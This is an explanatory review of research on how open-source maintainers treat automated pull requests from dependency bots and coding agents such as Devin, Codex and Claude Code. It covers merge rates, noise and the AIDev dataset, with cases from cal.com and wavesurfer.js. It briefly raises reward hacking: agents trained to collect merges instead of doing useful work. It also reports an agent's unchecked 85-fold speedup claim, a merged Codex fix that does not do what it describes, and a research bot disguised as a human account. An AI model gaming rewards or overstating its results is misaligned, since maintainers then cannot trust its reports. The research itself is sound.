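# Why maintainers accept or reject automated pull requests, and what coding agents should learn

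## Pull requests, bots and coding agents

An automated pull request is a change to a software project's code proposed by a program instead of a person. Open-source projects have received them for about a decade, at first from bots, which follow fixed rules to do tasks such as updating outdated libraries. Since the end of 2024, a fast-growing number have come from coding agents, which use a language model to plan, write and submit changes with little human help. Maintainers, the people who run a project, still decide which changes to accept, and they reject many of these. Benchmarks for coding agents mostly measure whether the code passes tests, and sometimes how fast it runs, rather than whether maintainers would accept it.

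### How a change enters a project

A repository holds a project's files and the history of every edit to them. A recorded edit, or a batch of edits recorded together, is called a commit. Most of the projects that researchers study keep their repositories on GitHub, a hosting site that adds discussion pages and permissions. Anyone can read a public repository there, but only some accounts can change its official version. The people who hold those accounts are the maintainers, who have the right and the duty to decide what enters the code. Some are paid by a company that owns the project, and many do the work in their spare time.

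Everybody else prepares a change on a separate copy of the code and then opens a pull request (PR). Maintainers usually do the same for their own work. The PR's page shows a description, the lines the change would add and delete (the diff), and a comment thread. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) calls a PR richer than a commit because other GitHub users can comment on it and developers choose whether to merge it. A PR often addresses an issue, an entry in the project's public list of bugs and requests.

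Opening a PR usually triggers continuous integration (CI), in which a server builds the changed code and runs the project's automated tests. Each test is a small program that calls part of the software with known input and checks the result. A failure means that either the change broke something or the test is out of date. If every test passes, the change hasn't broken anything the tests cover, but they may cover much less than users depend on.

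A maintainer then reviews the PR by reading the diff, commenting on particular lines, and either asking for changes or approving it. Merging adds the change to the official version. Researchers count a PR that is closed without being merged as a rejection. The merge rate is the share of all closed PRs that were merged.

In these records, bots sometimes merge pull requests, and rules for clearing out stale proposals sometimes close them. Russo (2026) warns in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that the data do not distinguish such events from a person's decision. Some pull requests are also merged with no visible sign that anyone read them. Of the merged agent PRs that Russo examined, 57.7% were merged within six minutes of opening, while those that drew a review or a comment took a median of 2.2 hours.

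### A worked example: cal.com 21371

Cal.com makes open-source scheduling software that shows visitors the free appointment times in someone's calendar. Devin, a coding agent sold by Cognition, submitted pull request 21371 to Cal.com. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of performance fixes by agents, describes the case in detail.

The problem was in getSlots, the function that works out the bookable times. According to Devin's description, it took around 6 seconds when a calendar held hundreds of date ranges. The old code compared each candidate time with every slot it had already found, to check whether the candidate fell inside one. Nested loops like this slow down quickly as the input grows. *Finding and fixing O(n²) performance bottlenecks*, an undated post by Keith Williams, cal.com's head of engineering, gives figures for a similar function, in which 100 slots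 and 50 busy periods require 5,000 checks, while 500 slots and 200 busy periods require 100,000.

Devin's version keeps the slot boundaries in a sorted list, searches backwards from the latest one and stops as soon as it finds a boundary earlier than the candidate. It also skips duplicate slots. The change to the function added 37 lines and deleted 24, all in one file. Another 49 lines added a timed test, which builds a calendar of up to 2,000 date ranges and fails if getSlots takes 2 seconds or more. In the pull request description, Devin claimed that the running time fell from about 6 seconds to about 70 milliseconds, a speedup of roughly 85 times.

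The PR opened at 01:51, and three minutes later the maintainer keithwillcode suggested tightening the test's bound from 2 seconds to 1. A second maintainer, emrysal, approved the PR at 03:00, and keithwillcode merged it in the same minute. Nobody in the thread reported rerunning the old and new code to check the claimed figure.

The timed test doesn't fill that gap, because it times only the new code against a fixed limit. If the old code did take 6 seconds on this workload, a limit of 1 second would catch a return to the old behaviour, but it wouldn't distinguish a speedup of just over sixfold from an 85-fold one. The only evidence for the 85-fold figure is therefore the agent's own statement. In the same post, Williams recommends the stricter practice of running benchmarks on realistic data in CI, comparing execution times on every PR, and blocking any merge that makes the code slower.

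Still, it would be unfair to call the merge careless, because a competent reader can see from the diff that the new search does less work than the old loop, whatever the exact factor. The description also ends with a line naming the person who asked Devin for the change, at the address keith@cal.com. Judging by the names, this was very likely the same maintainer who commented first and merged the PR. Cal.com had decided it wanted a faster getSlots before the PR existed.

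Maintainers can also revert a change after merging it. Devin had two other performance changes merged for the same release as this one, and keithwillcode reverted one of them, a cap of ten on simultaneous availability lookups, before the release went out.

### Who sent it, and who asked for it

The same diff can reach a maintainer in quite different circumstances, and much of the disagreement about automated contributions comes from mixing them up.

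Some projects install bots, the best known of which is Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside libraries a project relies on. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes such tools as reacting to well-defined triggers within a narrow scope and using templated messages. Maintainers know roughly what each PR will contain before they open it, and they can switch the bot off. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) counted 475,379 commits by Dependabot in 44,731 projects, using a snapshot of public code up to autumn 2025.

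An agent may instead work for someone inside the project, as Devin did at cal.com. GitHub's Copilot agent starts when a maintainer assigns it an issue, and Devin takes tasks through the chat program Slack or a web page, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, takes instructions at a developer's command line and can also write the PR and its description, as *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates. Such an agent may submit anything from a small bug fix to a whole new feature, but someone with standing in the project wanted the change and can answer for it.

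A change can also arrive unsolicited, when somebody with no role in the project points an agent at the repository and submits the result. If a stranger had sent the getSlots patch, the maintainers would have had to look beyond the diff to find out whether the slowness mattered to real users, whether anyone had run the code, and whether the sender would come back to fix anything it broke.

Russo identified the developer who launched the agent for 80% of the agent PRs in a sample of 316 repositories. Owners or members of the repository launched 43.8% of all the agent PRs, collaborators or earlier contributors 32.1%, and outsiders with no formal link 3.7%. Nearly all the PRs with no identifiable launcher came from Devin. Among human PRs in the same repositories, owners or members wrote 27.8% and outsiders 4.8%. So in this sample, most agent PRs came from people already involved in the repository,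 and owners or members were responsible for a larger share of agent PRs than of human ones.

The 3.7% figure probably understates the share of unsolicited PRs. Russo kept only repositories with at least ten PRs from agents and ten from people, which favours projects where somebody uses an agent routinely and excludes those that received only one or two agent PRs from outsiders. The middle category is also broad. Qi and colleagues observed that GitHub changes a bot account's label from "none" to "contributor" once a repository has merged a single PR from it, so the label doesn't necessarily indicate much of a relationship.

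The account that opens a PR also matters. Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules open PRs from their own bot accounts, so someone else has to merge them. OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open PRs from the account of the developer using them, who, as Qi and colleagues note, usually merges the change as well. A merge of this second kind is weak evidence about what a maintainer would accept from a stranger, because often the person who accepted the tool's output also chose and instructed the tool.

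### The AIDev dataset

Most recent studies of agent PRs use one dataset, AIDev, which researchers at Queen's University in Canada assembled from GitHub. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced it in July 2025 with PRs from five agents: Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The dataset has since roughly doubled and then nearly tripled. The second release in the table accompanied the 2026 conference on Mining Software Repositories (MSR), which challenged other researchers to study the dataset. Stars are bookmarks that GitHub users give to repositories they like, and researchers use them as a rough sign that a project is more than a private exercise.

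| Release | Agents | Records end | All agent PRs | Subset from more popular repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, July 2025 | 5 | 22 June 2025 | 456,535 | 7,122 (500 stars or more) |
| MSR 2026 | 5 | 1 August 2025 | 932,791 | 33,596 (over 100 stars) |
| Version 4 | 6, with Jules | 24 October 2025 | about 2.7 million | 71,677 (over 100 stars) |

The end date for version 4 comes from Qi and colleagues, who give it for the popular subset. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) gives November as the end of the collection.

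GitHub has no field that shows whether an agent wrote a PR, so researchers have to infer it. For the first release, Li and colleagues searched for traces that each product leaves. Codex, Copilot and Cursor put their names at the start of the name of the branch, the separate copy that holds the change. Devin has its own bot account. For Claude Code, they searched for a line crediting Claude as co-author. Peng and colleagues rebuilt the procedure and ran it on PRs up to June 2026. They separate confirmed signs, such as a known agent account, from probable ones, such as a branch name from the right period. They treat a co-author line on its own as a sign only of assistance and leave such PRs out of the agent group. Two studies described as following AIDev can therefore include different Claude Code PRs.

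Several features of the collection bear on every figure that comes out of it.

Codex opened about 90% of the PRs in the first release. In the MSR 2026 subset from repositories with over 100 stars, *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* counts 21,799 PRs from Codex, 4,970 from Copilot, 4,827 from Devin, 1,541 from Cursor and 459 from Claude Code. An average across "agents" therefore mostly reflects Codex, which works from its users' own accounts.

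The small Claude Code figure is a poor measure of how much people use it. Khosravani and Mockus searched commits instead of PRs and found 850,157 by Claude Code across 17,295 projects. Counting only PRs misses 79% of the projects they identified that way, while counting only commits misses essentially all of Codex's users. This matters less for a study of maintainers' decisions, since developers who commit directly to the official version don't ask anyone for approval. But AIDev covers only the work that agents submitted as PRs, so it can't represent everything they write. The "human" PRs that studies use for comparison are also an imperfect sample, because they are simply the ones with no visible trace of an agent, and some of their authors surely used one.

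AIDev also lacks two facts that are important to a study of acceptance. It stores each PR's text, agent and outcome, but not who merged it or the author's relationship to the project. Qi and colleagues had to fetch both from GitHub. The records stop in the autumn of 2025, and the agents in them are weaker than those of late 2026. Findings about the quality of their code therefore go out of date faster than findings about how projects treat contributors they don't know.

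### The question of reward

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. The model learns to do whatever raises the reward, including things its designers did not intend.

Computers can score code automatically. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of 2,294 real GitHub issues, counts an issue as resolved when hidden tests pass. Other benchmarks measure how much a patch speeds up a fixed workload. The same measurements can serve as rewards in training. Qi and colleagues contrast benchmarks, which score a performance fix by its measured speedup, with repositories, where the fix is judged by whether it is merged.

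The cal.com change would score well on tests and, if Devin's figures are right, on speed. Neither score would reflect that someone at the company had asked for the change, that the edit to the product stayed within one file, or that two people who would have to work with the code had reviewed it and were satisfied. These facts are part of what might be called social acceptability, which is whether a project's people want this change, from this sender, submitted in this way. Social acceptability also varies between projects. Russo found that rejection rates vary more across repositories for agent PRs than for human ones, and a score computed from the patch alone can't capture that variation. What does a score built on tests or speed leave out of a maintainer's decision, and how much of that could a reward include without teaching agents merely to collect merges?

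## What earlier bots showed about noise

Before coding agents appeared, bots mostly proposed small, repetitive changes that were easy to check. That makes these changes a useful test of what maintainers care about besides the code. Researchers who studied these bots kept hearing the same complaint about unwanted messages, notifications and proposals that took up people's attention. They came to call this problem noise.

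Most of the evidence concerns bots like Dependabot, which update the outside libraries a project relies on (its dependencies). *Dependency management bots in open-source systems* examined 54 tools from an existing dataset of bots. Only ten met a stricter definition of a bot, which required some human-like characteristics, and nine of those ten updated dependencies.

### Greenkeeper

A JavaScript project lists its libraries, and the versions it accepts, in a file called package.json. When a library had a new release, the Greenkeeper bot changed the version number in that file and opened a pull request. If the project had CI, it ran the tests with the new version. The diff might be a single line, but the new release could alter behaviour that the project depended on.

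*Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) compared 7,470 JavaScript projects. Of these, 2,578 had received pull requests from the Greenkeeper bot, 3,619 displayed a badge (a small image on the project's page that turns red when its libraries are out of date), and 1,273 used neither. The researchers counted the upgrades and downgrades in the history of every package.json file. Projects with Greenkeeper upgraded 1.6 times as often as projects with no tool. Yet developers merged only 32% of the bot's requests that CI had tested and 27% of the rest.

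These results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a project would have made 10 upgrades in a year on its own. A bot then sends 48 requests, and the maintainers merge 16 and make no other upgrades. The project has made 1.6 times as many upgrades, although two-thirds of the requests were not merged. Counting only merges would show the 16 successes but leave out the 32 interruptions.

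The two figures cover different events. Mirhosseini and Parnin counted every upgrade in a project's history, including those developers made by hand. A developer who saw six requests from Greenkeeper, updated all six libraries in one commit and closed the requests would add six upgrades and no merges. Bursts of releases have a similar effect. Greenkeeper users described library authors as "trigger happy", publishing a version and then correcting it several times within minutes, so every project using the library could get three to five requests in a row, of which a maintainer needs at most the last.

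The 1.6 figure may also overstate what the bot achieved. Mirhosseini and Parnin caution that they found only a correlation, and that more experienced developers may both choose such tools and upgrade more often. Projects with the badge, which opens no pull requests, upgraded 1.4 times as often as those with neither tool. Projects with Greenkeeper also made about one downgrade for every six upgrades, typically two or three days later, which suggests that the new version had broken something.

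Developers rejected or ignored most pull requests even when the tests passed. About 24% of the builds failed, and developers merged 2% of the pull requests behind them. They merged 32% of the tested pull requests overall, so they must have merged around four in ten of those that passed.

The study's survey helps explain this. It had 62 respondents, including seven Greenkeeper users. Respondents were mainly concerned about breaking changes, understanding what an update would affect, and the work of adapting their own code. They were least concerned about finding out that a new version existed, which was what Greenkeeper did best. Respondents also knew that tests miss things. One had upgraded an email-sending library and discovered that a rarely used feature no longer included default settings for services such as Gmail.

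Mirhosseini and Parnin concluded that a bot should justify its change with evidence. One of their examples was a measured performance gain, backed by a record of other projects that had made the same update, had similar gains and had not rolled it back.

### Dependabot, and why some projects dropped it

Dependabot, which GitHub bought in 2019, had features that addressed each of the main complaints about Greenkeeper. To reassure developers that an update was safe, it could display a compatibility score, the percentage of CI runs that passed when projects made the same version change. To control the volume, it let maintainers choose how often it checked for updates, exclude particular libraries, and limit how many of its pull requests could be open at once (five by default).

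*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,823 projects that had used Dependabot. Developers merged 70% of about 500,000 routine updates, half of them within about four hours. Some of the large apparent improvement over Greenkeeper may come from the sample, which included only active projects that had each merged at least ten Dependabot requests. It therefore leaves out anyone who tried the bot and ignored it from the start.

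The compatibility score was informative but rarely available. Developers merged 30% of the requests with a score below 80%, and 84% of those with a score of at least 95% but below 100%. However, only 3.4% of requests had a score, probably because too few projects had made the same version change and tested it.

Projects used the controls on volume more. The median project had received 204 requests from Dependabot. The libraries that generated the most requests were development tools, such as programs that check code style, which never reach a project's users. About 43% of the projects changed the settings that He and colleagues examined. When projects changed the limit on open requests more than 90 days after adopting Dependabot, they lowered it nearly two-thirds of the time. The researchers interpret this to mean that developers start with frequent updates, feel overwhelmed some months later,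 and then reduce the bot's activity.

Some turned it off. He and colleagues confirmed that 206 projects, or 11.3%, had dropped Dependabot. Only 27 left any record of why, and some of those gave more than one reason:

- Nine described notification fatigue. One developer called the alerts "annoying and pointless" and preferred to upgrade by hand.
- Seven wanted grouped updates. Dependabot put each library in its own request, so a family of related packages that released together produced a flood. Some packages also had to change together or the software would break.
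- Seven had trouble with a particular package manager, the program that installs a project's libraries.
- Five couldn't configure the bot the way they wanted.
- Three objected to the computing time it used, because every request, and every automatic refresh of a request, started another CI run.

With so few recorded reasons, the ranking could easily have been different. The departures also weren't all independent decisions, since 26 were in one organisation, octokit. But 141 of the 206 projects that left Dependabot moved to another automated method, usually Renovate, a rival bot that could group updates.

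Of the 131 developers who answered a survey, about 31% agreed that Dependabot often opened more requests than they could handle, and 47% disagreed. Several pointed out that this depends on how many libraries a project uses and how quickly those libraries change. Respondents most often wanted grouped updates, followed by support for more package managers and then automatic merging of updates that pass the tests. GitHub had refused to offer automatic merging because a malicious release could then spread through many projects without anyone reviewing it.

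Security updates should be the easiest to accept, since each one fixes a known vulnerability. Alfadel, Costa and colleagues, in *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests*, examined 13,003 closed Dependabot security pull requests from JavaScript projects. Developers merged 65.4%, often within a day, and the rest were closed unmerged.

Most of the requests in that last third went unmerged because they were no longer needed, not because maintainers declined them. Alfadel and colleagues read the discussions on the unmerged requests and found that a newer request had replaced the old one in 50.8% of cases, and a developer had already made the update by hand in 30.1%. In most of the remainder, the project had stopped using the library or another library prevented the update. Failed tests accounted for 3.2%, and a mismatch with the project's standards for 1.1%. Dependabot itself had closed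 about 94% of the unmerged requests.

So people had explicitly turned down perhaps 2% of all the closed requests. Treating the unmerged ones as examples of bad changes would mislabel nearly all of them. Not all of them were welcome, though. The median unmerged request stayed open for eight days, and some of those replaced by a newer request had probably just stayed open until another version came out. The records don't show whether a maintainer was waiting for a better version or had stopped reading.

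### Fifty-two uninvited recommendations

Dependency bots mostly work for projects that have signed up for them. In *Sorry to Bother You*, Chris Brown and Chris Parnin describe using a program called tool-recommender-bot to send 52 pull requests to open-source Java projects that hadn't asked for them.

Each request added Error Prone, a free tool that looks for common programming mistakes while Java code compiles. The bot edited the project's build file, pom.xml, so that the tool would run automatically. Its message explained what Error Prone does and showed every project the same short sample of code with a mistake in it. The researchers sent the requests from an account that looked like a person's because they had read that bots do better when they pass for human, and because the bot's original account had been flagged within a few hours.

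After a week, maintainers had merged 2 requests, closed 10 and left 40 unanswered. A contributor later removed one of the merged changes because it caused problems with the project's build.

Developers left 18 comments, and a few were friendly, even on requests that they rejected. Several people liked Error Prone itself but objected to what the request had done to their project. Five comments complained about formatting, because the bot had rewritten pom.xml with its own indentation and line breaks. One developer said the file was so altered that the actual change was impossible to see, and another mistakenly thought the bot had deleted important content. Eight comments mentioned broken builds. The builds mostly broke because Error Prone found mistakes in the existing code and reported them as errors, which stopped the code from compiling.

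To the maintainers, a stranger had offered a free tool along with a list of errors they had to fix before they could release anything. The bot couldn't reply when one maintainer asked whether the sender could fix the errors too, or when another asked for an estimate of how much longer each build would take and for findings from the project's own code instead of a generic example.

Brown and Parnin call this design a "naive telemarketer" because it sends a fixed message to people who didn't ask for it and can't adapt the message or answer questions. They built it as a baseline for better designs, so its 4% merge rate shouldn't be taken as typical of unsolicited changes. The 40 pull requests that got no response are also hard to interpret after only a week, since some of the projects may have been inactive. The maintainers' comments are better evidence than the merge rate. They show that maintainers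 sometimes agreed a change had merit, but also considered the work it would create.

### A bot that a team agreed to host

*Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot* (Wyrich, Hebig and colleagues, 2020) describes a bot that worked for 41 days alongside 11 software engineering students, who had agreed in advance to take part. The students were building on an existing Java program of about 18,000 lines. Refactoring means improving the structure of code without changing what it does, and the bot made simple changes of this kind, such as deleting unused variables.

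The students merged ten of the bot's 14 pull requests, left four open and rejected none. Two of the open requests were still useful. In each, the bot had deleted a parameter (an input to a function) because nothing used it, and the students realised the function should have been using it. They couldn't fix the bug quickly, so they kept the requests open as reminders.

At first the bot sent one pull request a day, at three in the afternoon. After 11 days the researchers interviewed the only two students who had dealt with it and adjusted it to suit them. It then ran only on Tuesdays and Thursdays, when the team met, and stopped whenever four of its requests were open. This cap was an early, small-scale version of the limits that some projects now place on pull requests.

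The cap didn't work as intended. The bot opened 11 requests in the first phase but only three in the longer second phase, and the students dealt with fewer requests. Old requests filled the quota and kept new ones out. Some students liked having a short list to work through, but most, including the two who had asked for the cap, decided afterwards that it had been a mistake.

The cap had exposed a different problem. Few of the students felt responsible for reviewing the bot's work. Human teammates had trouble finding reviewers too, but they could walk over to somebody and insist. By far the most common suggestion in the final interviews was to make particular people responsible for the bot's requests. Like Dependabot's users, the students also wanted the bot to combine small changes into fewer, larger requests.

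Compared with Brown and Parnin's experiment, this one seems to show that permission matters a great deal, but the two also differ in other ways. Deleting an unused variable requires much less of a team than adopting a new tool, and students who have agreed to join a study may be kinder than maintainers. Wyrich and colleagues describe some further support from a study by Marcilio and colleagues, in which a program prepared 920 small code fixes. The researchers submitted these by hand, in 38 pull requests, to 12 projects that had already expressed interest, and answered the reviewers' questions themselves. Maintainers accepted 84% of the requests. Since those projects had both given consent and had a person to talk to, we can't tell which made the difference.

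### How long bots wait

Like the students, developers across GitHub tended to neglect bots. Public records from January 2019 to May 2020, with some months missing, include about 20.6 million pull requests opened on GitHub. Bots opened a third of them. Projects merged 37.4% of the bots' requests and 72.5% of the human ones. People took an average of 10.1 hours to merge a bot's request and 14 minutes to merge a person's. The first human response, whether a comment or a closure, took an average of 12.3 hours for bots and 13 minutes for people. People commented on about 2% of the bots' requests and 23% of the human ones.

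The bots' changes were much smaller on average, so length doesn't explain the delay. The delay might instead arise because most of the bots' requests were dependency updates, which are seldom urgent. Judging by the average of 14 minutes for human requests, many people also seem to have merged their own work almost at once. Times varied very widely around the averages, and the effect sizes were small, at 0.13 for the time to merge and 0.06 for the time to a first response. This standard measure divides the gap between two averages by the typical variation within each group.

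The merge rates include requests that were still open, so an ignored request lowers the rate as much as a rejected one. The bot studies differ in how they treat open requests and how they chose their projects, which explains some of the difference between their results.

| Bot | Had the project asked for it? | Requests | Merged | Basis of the percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tool-recommender-bot | No | 52 | 4% | All requests, after one week |
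| Greenkeeper | Usually | Not stated | 32% with CI, 27% without | All requests |
| All bots on GitHub, 2019–20 | Varies | 6,853,040 | 37% | All requests |
| Dependabot, security updates | Yes | 13,003 | 65% | Closed requests only |
| Dependabot, routine updates | Yes | 502,752 | 70% | Active projects with at least ten merges |
| Refactoring bot | Yes | 14 | 71% | All requests, after 41 days |

### A theory of noise

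Merge rates don't measure what it is like to receive a pull request. For *Don't Disturb Me*, Wessel, Wiese and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 people who worked with bots on pull requests: 18 maintainers, six of whom had also built bots, and three contributors. The interviewees brought up noise more than any other problem, and the researchers used their accounts to develop a theory of how noise arises and what effects it has.

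Noise starts with the bot's behaviour. Eight interviewees complained about frequency and timing, such as a series of near-identical requests, or a comment that needlessly brings a developer back to a page they left three minutes earlier. Five complained of long messages, full of figures and large graphics, in the middle of a discussion. Four described bots doing things nobody had requested. Orthographic Pedant, for example, searched GitHub for spelling mistakes and sent corrections to projects whose maintainers had never heard of it. Even correct fixes could annoy people because, as one interviewee explained, they "want to have agency, they want to have a choice."

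Some of this behaviour is deliberate, but much is accidental. A bot that closes inactive requests may crash, recover, and post all its missed comments at once. Even when it works properly, it comments on every old request on its first day, notifying everyone who follows the project. Developers also test new bots on live projects because they have nowhere else to test them.

Whether people experience the result as noise depends on who they are and what their project is used to. A long explanation might help a newcomer and irritate someone who has seen it many times, although one maintainer worried that newcomers found such messages overwhelming too. The noise also gets worse when several bots work on the same repository. One interviewee had worked with 30 on one repository, each commenting independently. Eight of the 21 interviewees raised this kind of crowding, as many as complained about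 frequency. Comments are a large part of the problem because they are most of what bots produce. *The Secret Life of Bots in Pull Requests* (Wei, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined 16,989 pull requests from 128 Apache Foundation projects and found that comments made up 77.1% of the bots' activity.

The next step in the theory is information overload, which disrupts both conversation and daily work. A bot's message can separate a question from its answer, and people miss comments from colleagues among the automated ones. Each notification also interrupts the developer, who has to open it to learn whether a person needs something. One interviewee estimated that it took five minutes just to establish that a message was spam. The interruption takes up the developer's time even if the bot's change is correct, and even if the developer closes it immediately.

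Projects respond to a noisy bot by turning off its comments, making it act less often, or rewriting its messages. Individuals stop following the repository. Wessel and colleagues observe that these measures mostly manage noise instead of preventing it. When someone stops following a repository, the bot still posts as much as before, and that person presumably also misses what humans write there.

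The theory explains Greenkeeper and Dependabot well, and the ten interviewees who commented on a draft agreed with it. But we can't tell from it how common any of the problems are. The researchers found some interviewees by searching for people who had posted about bots, and they picked projects that used several bots, so people with strong opinions were probably more likely to take part.

### Proposed remedies

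Since most projects can't rewrite the bots they use, one proposal was to add another bot to manage them. Wessel, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) developed the idea with 32 practitioners in *Bots for Pull Requests*. Each practitioner watched a three-minute film, set about ten years in the future, in which a maintainer's team is swamped by messages from its bots. They then described how an ideal mediator bot should behave in four situations: when a newcomer submits a first change, when a developer needs to concentrate, when bots post too much, and when a bot malfunctions or sends spam.

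The sessions produced 22 design strategies. Participants imagined a mediator bot that would combine the other bots' reports into a single summary, with more detail for beginners and less for experienced maintainers. They also wanted a separate place for bot messages on the pull request page, to keep the main thread for people. The researchers built a prototype and used the practitioners' reactions to refine the strategies.

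Both ideas work better for messages than for proposed changes. A mediator can combine ten comments into one, but somebody still has to review every code change. Moving bots out of the main conversation could make things worse for a bot like the students' refactoring assistant, which too few people paid attention to.

In *Sorry to Bother You Again* (2020), Brown and Parnin studied how a bot could make its suggestions easier to act on. They recommend making the suggested action simple to carry out, giving useful information, and choosing the right place and time. To test the first recommendation, they showed 15 developers the same correction as an ordinary comment and as a suggested change that they could apply with a click. All 15 preferred the suggested change. This result is unsurprising, and none of the developers surveyed had to deal with hundreds of such suggestions.

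The evidence that timing matters is stronger. In a study by Distefano and colleagues, which Brown and Parnin cite, developers fixed up to 70% of the problems a bug-finding tool reported during code review, but almost none when the tool sent them lists of bugs found overnight.

In *Autonomy Is An Acquired Taste*, Ghorbani, Cassee and colleagues studied how much a bot should do without being asked. They interviewed 12 open-source developers and then surveyed 56 people, 34 of whom were students. The survey showed pairs of invented GitHub discussions. In one version a bot added a bug fix on its own initiative, and in the other it waited until a developer called on it. Each respondent judged two pairs. They chose the bot that waited 62 times and the one that acted first 34 times, and had no preference in the other 16 cases.

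Respondents who used GitHub more than once a month split almost evenly, with 18 choices for the bot that waited and 19 for the one that acted. The paper's title comes from this result, but the survey compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone as they gained experience. Only ten of the 56 respondents could name a bot they had worked with. The safest reading is that no single level of initiative suits everyone, so Ghorbani and colleagues recommend more settings to let each project choose its own.

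Dependabot's users had asked for much the same. But settings help only when the project controls the bot. The maintainers who received Brown and Parnin's 52 requests had no configuration file to edit, and could only merge each request, close it or leave it unanswered.

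## Merge rates and what predicts a merge

Projects merge coding agents' pull requests much more often than those from Brown and Parnin's uninvited bot, but the rates vary widely between studies. Watanabe and colleagues found that projects merged 83.8% of pull requests written with Claude Code and 91.0% of comparable human ones. For changes meant to make software faster, Peng and colleagues report merge rates of 54.4% for agents and 73.3% for people. Qi and colleagues found that projects had merged 57% of 1,105 closed performance fixes by agents.

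Agents have lower merge rates than people in both comparisons, by 7 and 19 percentage points. But the agents' rates differ by 29 points between the comparisons, so which pull requests are compared seems to matter at least as much as whether a person or a program wrote them.

### Why the headline rates differ

Watanabe and colleagues searched for the phrase "Generated with Claude Code" in pull requests from February to April 2025. They compared these with requests that the same developers had written in the same repositories without visible help from an agent, and dropped 176 agent requests that had no match. Projects merged 91.0% of the human-written requests, which suggests that they generally liked these developers' work. The matching probably raised both merge rates by excluding developers who had sent the project no other work. It also makes the 7-point gap more informative, since neither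 the developer nor the repository can explain it. The type of change might still explain it, because the median agent request added 48 lines, twice as many as the median human one.

Peng and colleagues sampled 1,130 agent pull requests and 1,130 human ones from repositories with at least 100 stars, with equal numbers from each week up to June 2026. They calculated the merge rate from all requests, including those still open, whereas the other two studies counted only closed ones. Including open requests lowers the rate. Qi and colleagues' data contain 625 merged fixes, 480 rejected and 157 open, so the merge rate is 57% among closed fixes and 50% among all fixes.

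Acceptance rates also vary by task. According to *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), projects accepted 84.0% of agents' chores (routine housekeeping), 82.1% of their documentation changes, 66.1% of their new features and 55.4% of their performance changes. A study of performance work will therefore report a lower rate than a study of all agent pull requests.

Even a single agent's merge rate can vary widely. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) counted 9,799 closed requests in repositories with at least 500 stars, excluding those that only bots had reviewed. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 requests that changed infrastructure code, which describes the servers, networks and permissions a system needs. It distinguished between requests that openly came from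 an agent and requests opened by a developer or a bot in which only the commits showed an agent's involvement.

| Study and type of request | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor | Copilot | Devin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues: all tasks, 10 stars or more | – | 84% | – | – | – |
| Peralta and colleagues: all tasks, 500 stars or more | 71% | 61% | 71% | 59% | 54% |
| Qi and colleagues: performance fixes, over 100 stars | 73% | 73% | 42% | 50% | 30% |
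| Barrak and colleagues: infrastructure, agent disclosed | – | 88–90% | – | 70% | 43% |
| Barrak and colleagues: infrastructure, agent visible only in commits | – | 88–90% | – | 87% | 66% |

Devin comes last wherever it appears, but Cursor moves from joint first to second last. Copilot gains 16 points when a developer submits its commits instead of letting it open the request. (Devin's 66% comes from only 88 requests.)

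Barrak and colleagues also show how pooling repositories can reverse a comparison. Across all repositories, projects merged 87.4% of pull requests whose agent was visible only in the commits and 78.9% of human ones. Within the same repository, and after adjustment for size, tool and month, the merge rate for those agent requests was 4.0 percentage points lower than for human ones.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a lenient project merges 95% of human requests and 90% of agent ones, while a strict project merges 60% and 55%. If agents send nine-tenths of their requests to the lenient project and people split theirs evenly, the pooled merge rates are 86.5% for agents and 77.5% for people, even though agents do worse in both projects. Something similar happened in the real data. Projects that received these agent requests merged 86.2% of their human requests, compared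 with 75.6% in other projects. Requests that openly came from an agent had a merge rate 2.6 points below that of human requests in the pooled data, but 10.4 points below within repositories.

### How *Merged, Not Measured* chose its cases

A passing test can't show that a change makes software faster, so maintainers have to look for a measurement to find out. This makes performance fixes useful for studying whether evidence affects the decision to merge. *Merged, Not Measured* examines these fixes in the most detail.

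Qi and colleagues started with the 71,677 agent pull requests in version 4 of AIDev. They narrowed these to 7,660 with a text filter for language typical of performance work, such as "takes too long". Two language models read each of these, and a third settled disagreements. This left 1,613 whose main change was meant to stop the product wasting time, memory or other resources. Two researchers then independently checked every one, and a third resolved disagreements, leaving 1,262 fixes in 582 repositories. Most of the requests removed at this last step were new features or cleanup whose descriptions merely mentioned performance.

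For each fix, the researchers recorded what caused the inefficiency, how the agent removed it, how many parts of the code the fix changed, what its tests checked, and whether its description reported a measurement. They also ran 53 of the fixes to check the claimed gains.

Projects merged 57% of the fixes overall, but almost none of those from January to April 2025, when nearly all the fixes came from Devin. From May onwards, the monthly rate stayed between 53% and 69%. More popular repositories also merged a smaller share of fixes. The merge rate was 44% for the third of fixes that went to the most popular repositories, compared with 64% for the third that went to the least popular.

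### Who merges the change, and who closes it

Qi and colleagues call a user the operator when an agent works from that user's own GitHub account. Operators merged most of the accepted fixes from these agents: 81% for Codex, 95% for Cursor and 84% for Claude Code. Of the 306 fixes that operators merged, 209 were merged within an hour, and 97% of those 209 had no written comment from a person.

One merged pull request was in wavesurfer.js, a library that draws sound waves on web pages. Codex wrote a 19-line fix that was supposed to store a recording's frequency data so that zooming in wouldn't require calculating it again. The project's owner opened the pull request and merged it four minutes later, so it counts as a success in the data. But the new code checks a stored value that it never sets, so it recalculates the frequencies every time it draws decoded audio.

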